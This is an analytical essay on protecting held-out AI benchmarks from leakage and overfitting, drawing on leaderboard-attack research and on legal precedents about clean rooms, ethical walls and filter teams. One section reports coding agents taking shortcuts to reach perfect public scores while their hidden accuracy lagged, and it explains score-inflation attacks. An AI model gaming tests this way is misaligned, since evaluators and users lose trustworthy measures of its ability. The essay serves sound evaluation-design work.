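With 100 answer sheets and 1,000 questions, the attacker would score about 60%, despite knowing nothing about the subject. On fresh questions, the same attacker would score 50%. Discarding the low-scoring sheets, as Blum and Hardt did, gives about 57%.

The attack uses only whether each score was above or below half, so ordinary rounding gives little protection. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, about 3 points here. Rounding to the nearest 5 points would give most random sheets the same score of 50%, but an attacker who had a sheet scoring close to 52.5% could make small random changes to it and see which way the score rounded.

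The best-known real case was much less elaborate. ImageNet (2015), an image-recognition contest, announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, about four times the limit of two a week. The organisers said that so many tries let a team pick the luckiest of several similar systems and use its test results to choose its next research direction. They asked the team to stay away for 12 months, and the team apologised for what it called a mistake.

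### Rationing the feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A score can improve by a fixed margin only so many times before it reaches 100%, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the test. With k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows like √(k/n). The Ladder's is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)<sup>1/3</sup>, so the number of submissions hardly affects it. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the Ladder and makes the error shrink like n<sup>−0.4</sup> instead of n<sup>−1/3</sup>.

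The guarantee is nearly useless for a small test. With 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the error is under about 33 points. The rule does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt ran their attack against a version that sets its own margin, using 4,000 questions, and the reported score stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, and the rankings barely changed, so the rule probably has little effect on honest contestants.

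The Ladder assumes one account per team. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team with 30 accounts, like Baidu's, could require a test 30 times as long.

*Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, a method that also limits what the developer is told, and adds noise. The developer works freely on a training set and can consult the held-out set only through a program. When the developer asks how accurate a model is, the program compares the model's accuracy on the two sets. If the two figures roughly agree, the program returns the training figure, so the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they don't, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. After returning a set number of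 these noisy figures, the program stops answering.

Because of the noise, changing any one held-out example barely changes the probability of any answer. Dwork and colleagues proved that a model chosen with the help of such answers will perform about as well on new data as on the held-out set. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

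One demonstration of the reusable holdout used 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 meaningless variables and a random label. An analyst picked the 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels best, checking each against the held-out set. With an ordinary holdout, the measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. The reusable holdout gave a valid estimate, to within its tolerance of about 4 points. In a second run, 20 of the variables did carry information, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The method added less noise in these runs than the proof requires, so they show that it works on this example but do not test the guarantee.

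The method would be hard to use for most AI tests because it requires the training set and the held-out set to come from the same source. ARC's public and semi-private puzzles, for instance, differ in difficulty, so the program would keep finding disagreements that had nothing to do with overfitting and would soon use up its budget.

### The Kaggle evidence

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting in practice, in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle splits a competition's test examples into a public part and a private part, usually at random. During the competition, contestants see only their scores on the public part, and the private part decides the winner. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

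Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap between public and private test scores was typically less than one percentage point. The few large gaps occurred where there were other problems, such as a split that wasn't random or a public test of only 90 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test, and they question whether limits on reusing tests do any good.

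The contestants were clearly not using the attack Blum and Hardt had described. The busiest competition scored by accuracy received 35,247 submissions on about 249,000 public examples. On a yes-or-no test of that size, one attacker submitting that many random answer sheets could have beaten chance by 12 percentage points.

Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who react only to clear improvements are already, in effect, following the Ladder rule. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) offers another explanation, that successful methods have short descriptions, which can hold little information about particular test questions. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this explanation with AI agents that developed models for eight tasks. A second agent largely reproduced the first one's results from only a 32-token summary of its method, without access to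 the validation set (the data used to compare versions).

### Does this reassure today's developers' customers?

Kaggle's results apply only in part to AI evaluations. An AI developer that advertises its score on a held-out test gains directly from inflating it, whereas a Kaggle contestant gained nothing by inflating the public score, because the prize depended on the private one. Kaggle also limited how often contestants could submit, so its records aren't evidence that such limits are unnecessary. Most of Kaggle's tests were also much larger than FrontierMath or the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

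AI tests also tend to report more detail. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies tests that give a separate score for each of several tasks. The Ladder works because few submissions set a new record, but with many tasks a submission can easily be the best under *some* weighting of them. If the number of tasks is fixed, the test length needed to keep the best scores accurate grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches a modest multiple of that logarithm, the required length grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

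Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending some questions to one model and the rest to another, so the majority-vote trick isn't limited to yes-or-no questions. When the attacker learned the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones 95% of the time. When the attacker learned only new records in the overall score, this happened 49% of the time. The attacks were deliberate and used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

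AI agents can make that many submissions without tiring, but the evidence on how they behave is mixed. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), coding agents under repeated pressure to raise a public score reached 100% in all ten runs, while their hidden accuracy stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 usually took its first shortcut in the first or second round, before it could have learned much from scores alone, so this looks more like a faulty barrier than a leak through scores. Bertran and colleagues also got their agents to overfit, but only after giving them the validation data and telling them to maximise the score regardless of the consequences.

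*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing final entries by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of competitions where research agents won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain would come from luck in picking the best of many test scores, so the figure overstates the harm from reusing the validation set. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that public scores in one track of an agent contest didn't predict hidden scores (rank correlation −0.13), but the published p-value implies only about 11 teams, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

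When each developer takes a secret test a few times, picking the best of several versions is probably a larger danger than the majority vote. The majority vote requires many submissions and an intention to cheat, but a developer can pick its luckiest version while believing it is the best.

### How often, and how finely

The formulas above give rough limits. The table shows the gains in percentage points for a model whose true score is 50%, assuming independent errors.

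| Questions in the test | Gain from the best of 27 equal versions | Gain from a majority vote of 27 random sheets | Random sheets needed to gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 | about 250 |

To keep an attacker from using the scores to gain 5 points, an evaluator with 400 questions should give each developer fewer than ten scores, counting private runs and all of the developer's accounts. With 10,000 questions, the limit could be a couple of hundred. These limits are cautious because an honest developer would gain less than an attacker.

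Rounding a 400-question score to the nearest 2 or 3 points loses little information, since chance moves it by that much anyway. Developers may need even less detail. Bertran and colleagues told some agents only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, and those agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the researchers could guarantee the seventh improved model's accuracy to within 4.7 points. With 400 questions, they could guarantee it only to within 17 points, so even yes-or-no feedback can't make a short test safe in the worst case.

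The information leaked by accept-or-reject decisions can add up over repeated tests. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) counts one bit for each round in which an automated search learns whether the evaluator accepted its program, so a thousand rounds leak up to a thousand bits. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes giving agents only accept-or-reject decisions, setting a total allowance for error in advance, and dividing it among all possible sequences of decisions.

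Safety testing makes this harder, because a developer that has to fix a fault needs to know which task its model failed. An evaluator can give that detail on one set of questions and take the published score from another. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), which shows how to infer test answers from log-loss scores, recommends ranking contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score. Someone has to write the second set and replace it after use.

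## Clean-room engineering and what courts accepted as proof

An evaluator has to tell developers something about a test without giving away the questions. Software companies had a similar problem in the early 1980s, when they wanted to build computers that ran the same programs as IBM's personal computer. IBM held the copyright on the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program on a chip that starts the machine and passes requests from other software to the hardware. IBM had printed its code in a technical manual, so any engineer might have read it.

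*Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) reports that Compaq used a clean room in 1982, keeping the engineers who studied IBM's BIOS apart from those who wrote the new one. Phoenix Technologies used the same method and sold its BIOS to other computer makers from 1984. By the usual account, the Phoenix programmer had worked on Texas Instruments processors and had never written code for the Intel chip in IBM's machine. No court ruled on the Phoenix BIOS, so this example doesn't show how a judge would have viewed the method.

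A clean room is meant to rule out access to the original program, because American judges consider access when deciding whether someone copied it. Direct evidence of copying is rare. Fenwick's *Intellectual Property Bulletin Spring 2008* (2008), a law firm's newsletter, explains that judges presume copying if the accused had access to the original and the two works are substantially similar in the parts that copyright protects.

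### Running a clean room

The company first lists the information it has to keep out, then chooses people who have never had it. IPWatchdog's *Clean Room Development to Prevent the Spread of ‘Infectious IP’* would exclude anyone who might reasonably be thought to have seen the original and anyone who has worked closely with its developers. For a BIOS, that meant finding a competent programmer who had not read IBM's manual.

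A separate team studies the original and writes the specification. This team may look at everything the company can lawfully obtain. The specification might state which number a program must supply to print a character on the screen and what the BIOS returns afterwards, but it would leave out the instructions IBM used to print the character.

The specification then goes to a monitor, who compares it with the original. If the monitor finds protected material, the team that wrote the specification must revise and resubmit it. Later messages about the product also go through the monitor. The programmers may send questions directly to the other team, but the monitor gets a copy, because the answer to even an innocent question can reveal protected material.

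An IPWatchdog article insists that the monitor come from outside the company and that the fee not depend on the product's success. Its author has worked as a paid monitor and so has an interest in that advice, but there is a good reason to use an outsider. A monitor must know the original thoroughly to recognise pieces of it, so an employee in that job would be one more exposed person on the staff, in regular contact with the programmers.

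Everyone involved signs an agreement to follow the rules and to report any accidental message at once. The monitor keeps the correspondence and compares the finished product with the original. IPWatchdog expects these records to catch almost any violation, which seems optimistic, since two engineers can talk over lunch without leaving a record. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft guide by trade-secret lawyers, warns that a company could follow every recommendation and still have an ineffective clean room, or skip some and have an effective one.

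### NEC's isolated programmer

The best-known clean-room evidence comes from a case about processors that were not developed in a clean room. In 1984 the Japanese company NEC launched the V20 and V30, which could replace Intel's 8088 and 8086 and ran the same programs faster. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the instructions inside a processor that carry out each command in a program.

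In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, Judge Ingram (1986) recorded that both sides agreed NEC had had access to Intel's microcode, and that NEC's earlier chips were bit-for-bit copies of Intel's. According to *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023), Hiroaki Kaneko, the main author of NEC's new microcode, had extracted and studied Intel's. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel vs. NEC* (1988) reported that Intel also pointed to similar errors in the two versions, the speed of NEC's work and its sparse records. NEC replied that the hardware had left its programmers little choice.

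The first trial ended in July 1986. NEC's American lawyers feared defeat and commissioned a second version of the microcode so the company could keep selling its chips if it lost. They chose Gary Davidian, who had written microcode for another computer maker, Data General, and had never seen Intel's. He worked at home in California from a specification, a program that imitated the V20, and a set of tests his code had to pass. He had six months, with a bonus for each day he finished early, and he finished in 15 days.

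Davidian's microcode resembled both Intel's and NEC's in places, and NEC offered it as evidence. Ingram then withdrew from the case because he owned $80 of Intel stock through an investment club, and Judge William Gray heard it again. In February 1989 Gray ruled that copyright can protect microcode but that Intel had lost its copyright because some of its licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice. He also ruled that NEC had not infringed the copyright anyway, and Tech Monitor thought this finding was more important. Babbage reports that Gray called Davidian's microcode "compelling evidence".

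The value of this evidence can be put as a ratio. A resemblance supports an accusation of copying only as far as it would be less likely without copying, so its strength is

Pr(resemblance | copying) / Pr(resemblance | no copying)

If programmers working independently would write the same short routine nine times out of ten, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a match is almost worthless as evidence. If they would do so once in a thousand times, the ratio could be close to 1,000. Without Davidian's version, Gray would have had to rely on expert opinion to judge which kind of routine he was looking at. Davidian was only one programmer, but the microcode consisted of many short routines, and each allowed a separate comparison.

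So the experiment showed that the hardware and the instruction set could produce these similarities without copying, but it didn't show that Kaneko had copied nothing. He could have copied only routines that any competent programmer would have written the same way, and no comparison of the code would reveal it. Davidian's version also couldn't excuse similarities between NEC's and Intel's microcode that it did not share. Tech Monitor reported that NEC called Davidian's version very similar to Intel's microcode, while Intel saw significant differences.

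The isolation also had a possible weak point, because Davidian regularly sent questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo. Babbage describes a firewall between Davidian and the engineer who studied the Intel chip, but doesn't mention an independent monitor reading the correspondence. If an answer from Tokyo had hinted at Intel's solution, the resulting similarity would have seemed to be required by the hardware. There is no sign that this happened.

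Davidian's speed also helped NEC. Intel had treated fast work as a sign of copying, but Davidian finished in about two weeks without access to Intel's code. The comparison is a little unfair, because he started with a complete specification and ready-made tests.

NEC had a good reason to run such an experiment. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, Gray (1989) held that the accused company should have to show that technical constraints limited its choices, so NEC needed evidence of those constraints.

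### Altai's rewrite after a leak

Computer Associates v. Altai began when Claude Arney, a programmer, left Computer Associates for its competitor Altai in 1984 and stole the source code of ADAPTER, a program that let other software run on several IBM operating systems. At Altai he wrote a similar program, OSCAR, and copied about 30% of it from ADAPTER. According to Judge Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, nobody else at Altai knew about the copying until Computer Associates sued in 1988.

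James Williams, who had recruited Arney, then organised a rewrite. He locked away the stolen code, kept Arney out of the work and assigned it to eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR. They could not see the old version or talk to Arney. Williams gave them short descriptions of what each part had to do, based mainly on an older Altai product. The rewrite took about six work-months.

Williams was the weak point. He never looked at ADAPTER, but before writing the descriptions he had gone through OSCAR with Arney to find out which parts were stolen. Computer Associates argued that he had learned about ADAPTER in those conversations. No independent monitor had read his descriptions before the programmers got them.

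In his trial opinion, which Digital Law Online reproduces, Judge George Pratt assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER while rewriting OSCAR, without deciding whether Williams had learned too much. He found that Altai's staff had acted in good faith and had not used that access. He then compared the programs and ruled that the new OSCAR was not substantially similar to ADAPTER. Altai paid $364,444, all of it for the old version.

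On appeal, Walker approved this result and set out a three-step method for comparing programs:

1. Break the original program down into its parts, from single instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. Set aside everything copyright does not protect, such as ideas, features dictated by efficiency or by outside requirements, and material in the public domain.
3. Compare what is left with the other program.

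Altai's precautions therefore helped to establish its good faith, but the court judged the new program mainly by how similar it was to the original. The precautions would have mattered more in a trade-secret claim. Pratt wrote that he would have had to examine the rewriting process in detail if Altai had still faced such a claim, but he had dismissed it because he held that federal copyright law preempted it. The appeal court agreed in June 1992, then reversed its position in an amended opinion that December.

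### The emails in Nordstrom

Nordstrom Consulting v. M&S Technologies, decided in Illinois in 2008, comes closest of the three cases to a contaminated clean room. Nordstrom had written eye-chart software that M&S sold with its vision-testing equipment. After the companies fell out, M&S's president and an employee named Butler, who had access to Nordstrom's code, described what a replacement program should do, and programmers working elsewhere wrote it.

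Butler also emailed the programmers directly, without a monitor. Nordstrom said the emails contained code and advice on problems the programmers had run into. M&S said they contained only pseudocode, an outline of a program's logic that a computer can't run. Judge John Darrah called this a "possible violation of the clean room procedure" but held that it did not prove access, because Nordstrom had not shown that anything Butler sent resembled its protected code.

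M&S won the dispute over the new program without a trial. Chicago IP Litigation's *Nordstrom Consulting, Inc. v. M&S Techs., Inc* (2008) notes that Nordstrom offered no evidence or expert testimony to rebut M&S's account. Nordstrom might have got a trial if it had used a good expert.

Fenwick persuasively criticises the court's reasoning about access. Someone who knows the original can solve a programmer's problem with an insight taken from it, without sending any matching lines of code. If Butler had written the new program alone, the court would have said that Butler had access. Fenwick objects that dividing the same work between two people seems to have changed the court's answer.

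No judge in these three cases found that protected information had leaked into a clean room. This is weak evidence that clean rooms work, because none of the decisions depended on whether a leak had occurred. NEC's disputed microcode had not come from a clean room, Pratt assumed access without deciding whether there had been any, and Darrah left open whether Butler had broken the rules.

### A programmer trained on the original

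In March 2026 a dispute over a free software library raised the question of whether an AI model can work in a clean room. The library, chardet, guesses which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer for more than a decade, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite it and released the result under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the old code well and so had no right to do this.

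Blanchard agreed that this was not a clean room, but argued that a clean room is only one way to show that new code is independent. He measured similarity directly with JPlag, a program for detecting plagiarised code. By that measure, the new version was at most 1.29% similar to the previous one, compared with roughly 80% to 93% for other releases. Pratt did much the same in Altai when he assumed access and compared the programs.

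As a precaution, Blanchard also started from an empty folder and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or GPL. But Willison found a lapse recorded in the project's planning documents. Claude had looked at one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties, though tables of facts are among the parts of a program that copyright protects least.

Claude's training is a larger problem. Willison thinks the training data very likely included chardet, and Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, has no doubt that it did. IPWatchdog's standard would keep such a model off the clean team, because it may reasonably be thought to have seen the original. Telling it to ignore what it learned in training is an unenforceable written policy. Davidian could testify that he had never seen Intel's microcode, but only Anthropic could check whether Claude's training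 data included chardet, and even that check would not show how much the model remembered.

The new code may still be lawful. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that licence, because nobody had identified protected material left from the old version. Corbet points out that a low similarity score doesn't prove the new code is independent. A translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original. Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite but found both sides credible. As of March, no court had ruled, and Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers.

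### Using these methods for held-out tests

The filtered specification could be used for AI tests with little change. The evaluator, which knows the questions, would take the place of the team that studied the original, and the developer would take the place of the programmers. The evaluator can publish the skill being tested, the format, the permitted tools and the scoring rule. An independent monitor would check that document and, just as importantly, the later correspondence. If a model keeps crashing on one task, the developer will ask why, and a helpful engineer on the evaluator's side may repeat Butler's mistake by quoting the task in reply.

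The monitor would have to be much stricter than a court. Copyright leaves ideas free for anyone to use, and Walker's second step removes them before the comparison starts. In a hard mathematics test, the idea is often the most valuable part of a question. A developer who learns that a problem can be solved with a particular theorem has copied no wording and infringed no copyright, but its model's score on that problem is then weak evidence of its ability. For the same reason, searching the training data for matching text can't show that a developer didn't use the questions. The search would miss reworded or translated questions, just as JPlag would miss a Lisp version of chardet.

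Trade-secret law is a better guide because it concerns whether someone misused secret information, whatever the finished product looks like. Applying it to a held-out test means checking who had the questions, who sent what to whom, and what went into the training data.

An evaluator could also create an isolated control version of a test by giving its specification to new authors who have never seen the test and asking them to write a second set of questions. Running other companies' models on both sets, as with FrontierMath, would help distinguish a leak from a difference in difficulty.

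The developer could build a different kind of control by training a second model in the same way but without the suspect material. In the chardet dispute, such a model would show whether Claude could have written an equally good library without having seen the old one. This question matters little in copyright law but is central to interpreting a test score. A second full-sized model would be very expensive to train, and a small one would cost less but might understate the effect, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of leaked copies.

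Evaluators also lack a court's powers. Nordstrom's lawyers could put Butler's emails before a judge, and Intel's had a year and a half of pre-trial disclosure and argument. An evaluator sees a developer's messages and training records only if the developer agrees, so the evaluator has to secure that agreement before the test. The evaluator can also follow Gray and make the developer explain a suspicious result. If the evaluator has to prove the leak instead, it may, like Nordstrom, have a plausible complaint but too little evidence.

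## Ethical walls in law firms and government filter teams

In the clean-room cases, judges examined finished software to decide whether anyone had copied. Objections to a law firm's ethical wall usually reach court before anything has leaked, so the judge has to predict whether it will. There is seldom much evidence either way, so the result can depend on which side has to prove what.

### Screening a lawyer who changes firms

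Suppose a lawyer defends a drug company in a patent case and then joins the firm that is suing it. American ethics rules normally treat lawyers in one firm as sharing what they know, so the new firm would have to drop the case. Model Rule 1.10, which the American Bar Association wrote for the states to adopt or adapt, lets the firm keep the case if it screens the new lawyer. The screen is meant to keep the lawyers on the case from learning what the new lawyer knows about the drug company.

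DefenseWiki reproduces the conditions for screening a newcomer to the firm. The screen must be timely, which the official commentary takes to mean as soon as practical after the firm knows, or should know, that it needs one. The newcomer can take no part in the case. In practice, the firm also blocks their access to the files and periodically reminds colleagues not to discuss the case with them. The newcomer gets no share of the fee from the case but can still draw their usual salary or partnership share, so this condition reduces their financial interest in the outcome without removing it.

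The firm must promptly write to the former client to describe the screen, state that everyone has complied with the rules, note that a tribunal may be able to review the matter, and promise to answer questions and objections promptly. The newcomer and a partner in the firm must certify their compliance when the screen ends, and at reasonable intervals before then if the former client asks.

The notice is probably the most useful of these conditions, because the former client knows which secrets matter and can object early. The certificates are weaker, because the people who sign them would be in trouble if they admitted a breach, and the rule gives the former client no right to inspect the firm's records. States also differ in how much proof they require. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* requires a screen and a notice but no certificates. Washington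 State's *Rule LLLT RPC 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, which covers licensed legal technicians, requires a sworn description of the screen and lets either side ask a court to supervise it.

A similar rule would suit a developer that hires someone who helped write a held-out test. The developer would keep that person away from the training data and from anyone tuning a model, and would tell the evaluator immediately. The evaluator could then retire the questions the person knew.

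The exception covers only lawyers who join a firm from elsewhere. An opinion listed in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* says that a firm cannot use screening to insulate its existing members from each other's conflicts. In England, the accounting firm KPMG tried to use screening in roughly this way.

### Bolkiah v. KPMG

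KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the country's reserves, since 1983. Between 1996 and 1998, KPMG's forensic accountants also worked on a private lawsuit for Prince Jefri Bolkiah, the Sultan's brother and for many years the agency's chairman. They learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it. According to the House of Lords judgment in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), 168 KPMG staff worked for the prince and the firm earned about £4.6 million.

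That work ended by May 1998. In July, KPMG agreed to help the agency trace money that had left its funds, including money the prince was suspected of taking. KPMG did not tell him or ask for his consent.

KPMG took the barrier seriously. It chose staff who said they knew nothing confidential about the prince, though 11 of the 50 or so had done some work for him before. Most of the investigation took place in Brunei, and the London staff used a restricted room in a separate building. KPMG's solicitors held the papers from the earlier work, and the firm deleted the old electronic files from its servers. The solicitors interviewed everyone on the new job. They also reached 146 people from the earlier work, who confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. They could not trace another 23 who had left.

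The trial judge ordered KPMG to stop, but the Court of Appeal lifted the order. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored it. Lord Millett gave the main reasons. Mr Justice Laddie of the High Court of England and Wales quoted them at length three months later in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999).

Under Lord Millett's test, the former client must show that the firm holds his confidential information and that it may be relevant to work for someone with an opposing interest. The firm must then show no risk that the information will reach the people doing that work. KPMG had wanted the court to weigh a small risk against the new client's interests. Lord Millett refused, because a firm's duty is to keep the information confidential, not merely to take reasonable steps to do so. The risk still had to be real rather than "merely fanciful or theoretical".

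Lord Hope gave a good reason for putting this heavy burden on the firm. After a leak, the former client may find it very hard to prove how the information got out, who received it and what harm it did.

KPMG's wall failed largely because the firm had set it up for a single job. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) explains that Lord Millett contrasted it with the standing arrangements that good practice requires between departments in financial firms. KPMG had tried to divide one department, whose members moved between projects and were used to working together. Lord Millett said a wall should be an established part of the firm's structure and shouldn't depend on statements staff swore for the case. A standing wall between two departments might have been adequate, though the court didn't have to decide that.

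The number of people mattered too. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of letting something useful slip, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three people and 82% with 168 (1 − 0.99<sup>168</sup>). Many of the 168 were junior staff who probably knew little, so this overstates KPMG's problem, but it shows why a wall around a small team is so much easier to believe in.

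### Walls that courts accepted

In Laddie's own case, accountants at Robson Rhodes had been helping 659 members of a Lloyd's insurance syndicate sue its auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster. In March 1999 the two firms announced that they planned to merge. Only three people still at Robson Rhodes knew the members' strategy. One member told the court that even an innocent answer, or a silence, could give the other side an advantage.

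Robson Rhodes challenged the syndicate's lawyers to describe how a harmful leak might happen. Laddie did not think they should have to, since nobody can tell in advance how mistakes will be made. But he rejected their argument that a wall built for one occasion could never be adequate. He took Lord Millett to mean only that an established wall is more likely to work. He allowed the merger on strict conditions.

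Until the lawsuits ended, the three accountants could not share work premises or have professional contact with anyone connected with the disputed audits or the litigation. Laddie did not forbid them to meet socially, because he thought the risk of a leak at a Christmas party was too fanciful. The firm's solicitors kept the papers. The syndicate could send an independent specialist to check that the firm had deleted its electronic copies, and the firm would pay for the inspection if it had not. An evaluator could ask for a similar clause when a developer promises zero data retention.

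LeBoeuf, Lamb, Greene & MacRae, an American law firm, kept its case even though its safeguards were much weaker at the start. In July 2005, six lawyers who were pursuing a claim against an investment bank joined its London office. The firm had advised the same bank in the late 1990s, but its conflict check missed this, and it didn't put up a wall until August. The bank accepted that the new team would not get into its old files, but feared that confidential information could slip out through an offhand remark or a raised eyebrow.

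In *Gus Consulting GmbH v Leboeuf Lamb Greene & Macrae* (2006), the Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's decision that the firm had only just done enough. The old work was seven or eight years in the past, and nobody disputed the lawyers' honesty. The firm promised the court that it would put the two groups on different floors and that every April and October it would repeat its instructions, check the wall and report to the bank. A promise to a court is stronger than an ordinary company policy, because a judge can punish a breach as contempt.

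The burden of proof can also fall on the person who objects. In 2018 Glencairn, a maker of whisky glasses, was suing two companies that had hired the same small law firm. The lawyers in the first case had learned confidential settlement terms, so the firm put a different team on the second. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Glencairn had to prove the wall between the teams ineffective, because Glencairn had never been the firm's client. Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall* reports that Glencairn didn't have enough evidence.

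That distinction could matter in AI testing. A developer that hires an evaluator resembles a former client. A developer that shares a model with a government institute under a confidentiality agreement may be closer to Glencairn, and would have to prove that the institute's wall was failing without being able to see how it operates. A contract could settle the question by requiring the evaluator to prove that its wall works.

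Courts did not accept every wall after Bolkiah. Humphreys' *Chinese walls* mentions a July 1999 decision in which a judge found that solicitors had done too little to protect confidential information. In all these rulings, however, judges were predicting whether a wall would work, so the rulings show which arrangements persuaded them but not how often information leaked anyway.

### Prosecutors who read for other prosecutors

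When American investigators seize a suspect's files, some of the papers may be privileged, such as confidential communications with a lawyer or the lawyer's preparations for a case. The prosecution normally may not see these. The Justice Department therefore often gives the files first to a filter team (or "taint team") of prosecutors and agents who are not working on the case. They read everything, remove the privileged papers and pass on the rest. This keeps the trial team blind to the privileged papers, although others in the same department have read them.

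The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected such a plan in *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2006). Prosecutors wanted documents from a car-parts company, some of which might have contained its former owner's privileged communications. The filter team would have sent investigators anything it thought clearly unprivileged without first showing it to the former owner's lawyers.

Chief Judge Boggs compared the arrangement to leaving a fox in charge of a henhouse, because the filter team might want to protect privilege but would also want the investigation to succeed. It might take a narrower view of privilege than the owner's lawyers would, and it could make mistakes. In the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, a filter team had given investigators tapes of him talking to his lawyers.

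His best argument was that a filter team's mistakes would be harder to catch than those of the owner's lawyers. If the owner's lawyers did the sorting and claimed too much privilege, the government could challenge them, because they would have to list each document they withheld. But if the filter team overlooked a privileged document, the owner would never find out. A team that missed 1% of 5,000 privileged papers, for example, would let 50 reach the investigators.

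The government said that it would be cautious, since a leak could force it to prove in court that its evidence came from another source. It also argued that the owner's lawyers would deliberately delay the review, and Boggs took this seriously. He ordered the trial court to appoint a special master, an independent person who carries out a task for a judge. The special master would search the documents for names on a list of lawyers and law firms and send every document without a match to the grand jury. The owner's lawyers would review only the documents with a match.

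Boggs accepted that a filter team can be the more respectful choice when the government already has the papers. The Fourth Circuit's *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (2019) went further, because agents had already seized the files. They had copied about 52,000 emails belonging to a Baltimore lawyer suspected of obstructing an investigation into a client. Only 116 were to or from the client or contained the client's surname. Many of the others concerned the firm's other clients, some of whom the same prosecutors' office was investigating or prosecuting for unrelated crimes.

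Judge King wrote that deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, which a court can't hand over to prosecutors, let alone to the tax and drug agents on this filter team. A magistrate judge had also approved the plan before the search, without hearing from the law firm or knowing what the agents would take. King pointed to a recent failure in the same district, the *Elbaz* case, in which a filter team had released thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors.

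The government replied that the filter team worked in a different office and had no other part in the investigation. It had asked the firm for a list of clients with cases in the prosecutors' office so that it could check for conflicts, but the firm had refused, citing confidentiality. The government said that giving the firm search terms could have revealed to someone suspected of obstruction what the investigators were looking for. It also argued that another reviewer would cause delay and that a judge or special master would do the same work as the filter team.

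Letting the law firm do the sorting might tip off the suspect, which is a strong reason against it, but a special master can keep the search terms secret. King answered the last point by saying that judges and special masters have no stake in the result. The court gave the review to the magistrate judge.

Not all other courts have followed. According to LexBlog, the Eleventh Circuit later accepted a filter team because the searched party could first identify the papers it thought privileged. That step directly addresses Boggs's worry about unseen mistakes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) reported that a judge accepted a filter team in litigation over papers seized from Rudy Giuliani and disagreed with the Fourth Circuit's constitutional argument. Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, says courts routinely allow filter teams when the search is not of a law firm. *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse*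 (Podgor and Metcalf, 2023) compared high-profile cases and found an inconsistent approach that the government largely controls.

A filter review can also come too late, because it can't undo what investigators have already read. In October 2025, prosecutors in the case against James Comey, the former FBI director, asked for a quick filter review of old seized material. emptywheel's *Taint* (2025) reports that the judge refused, and that his order described a concern that the two main FBI investigators had already seen discussions among Comey's lawyers.

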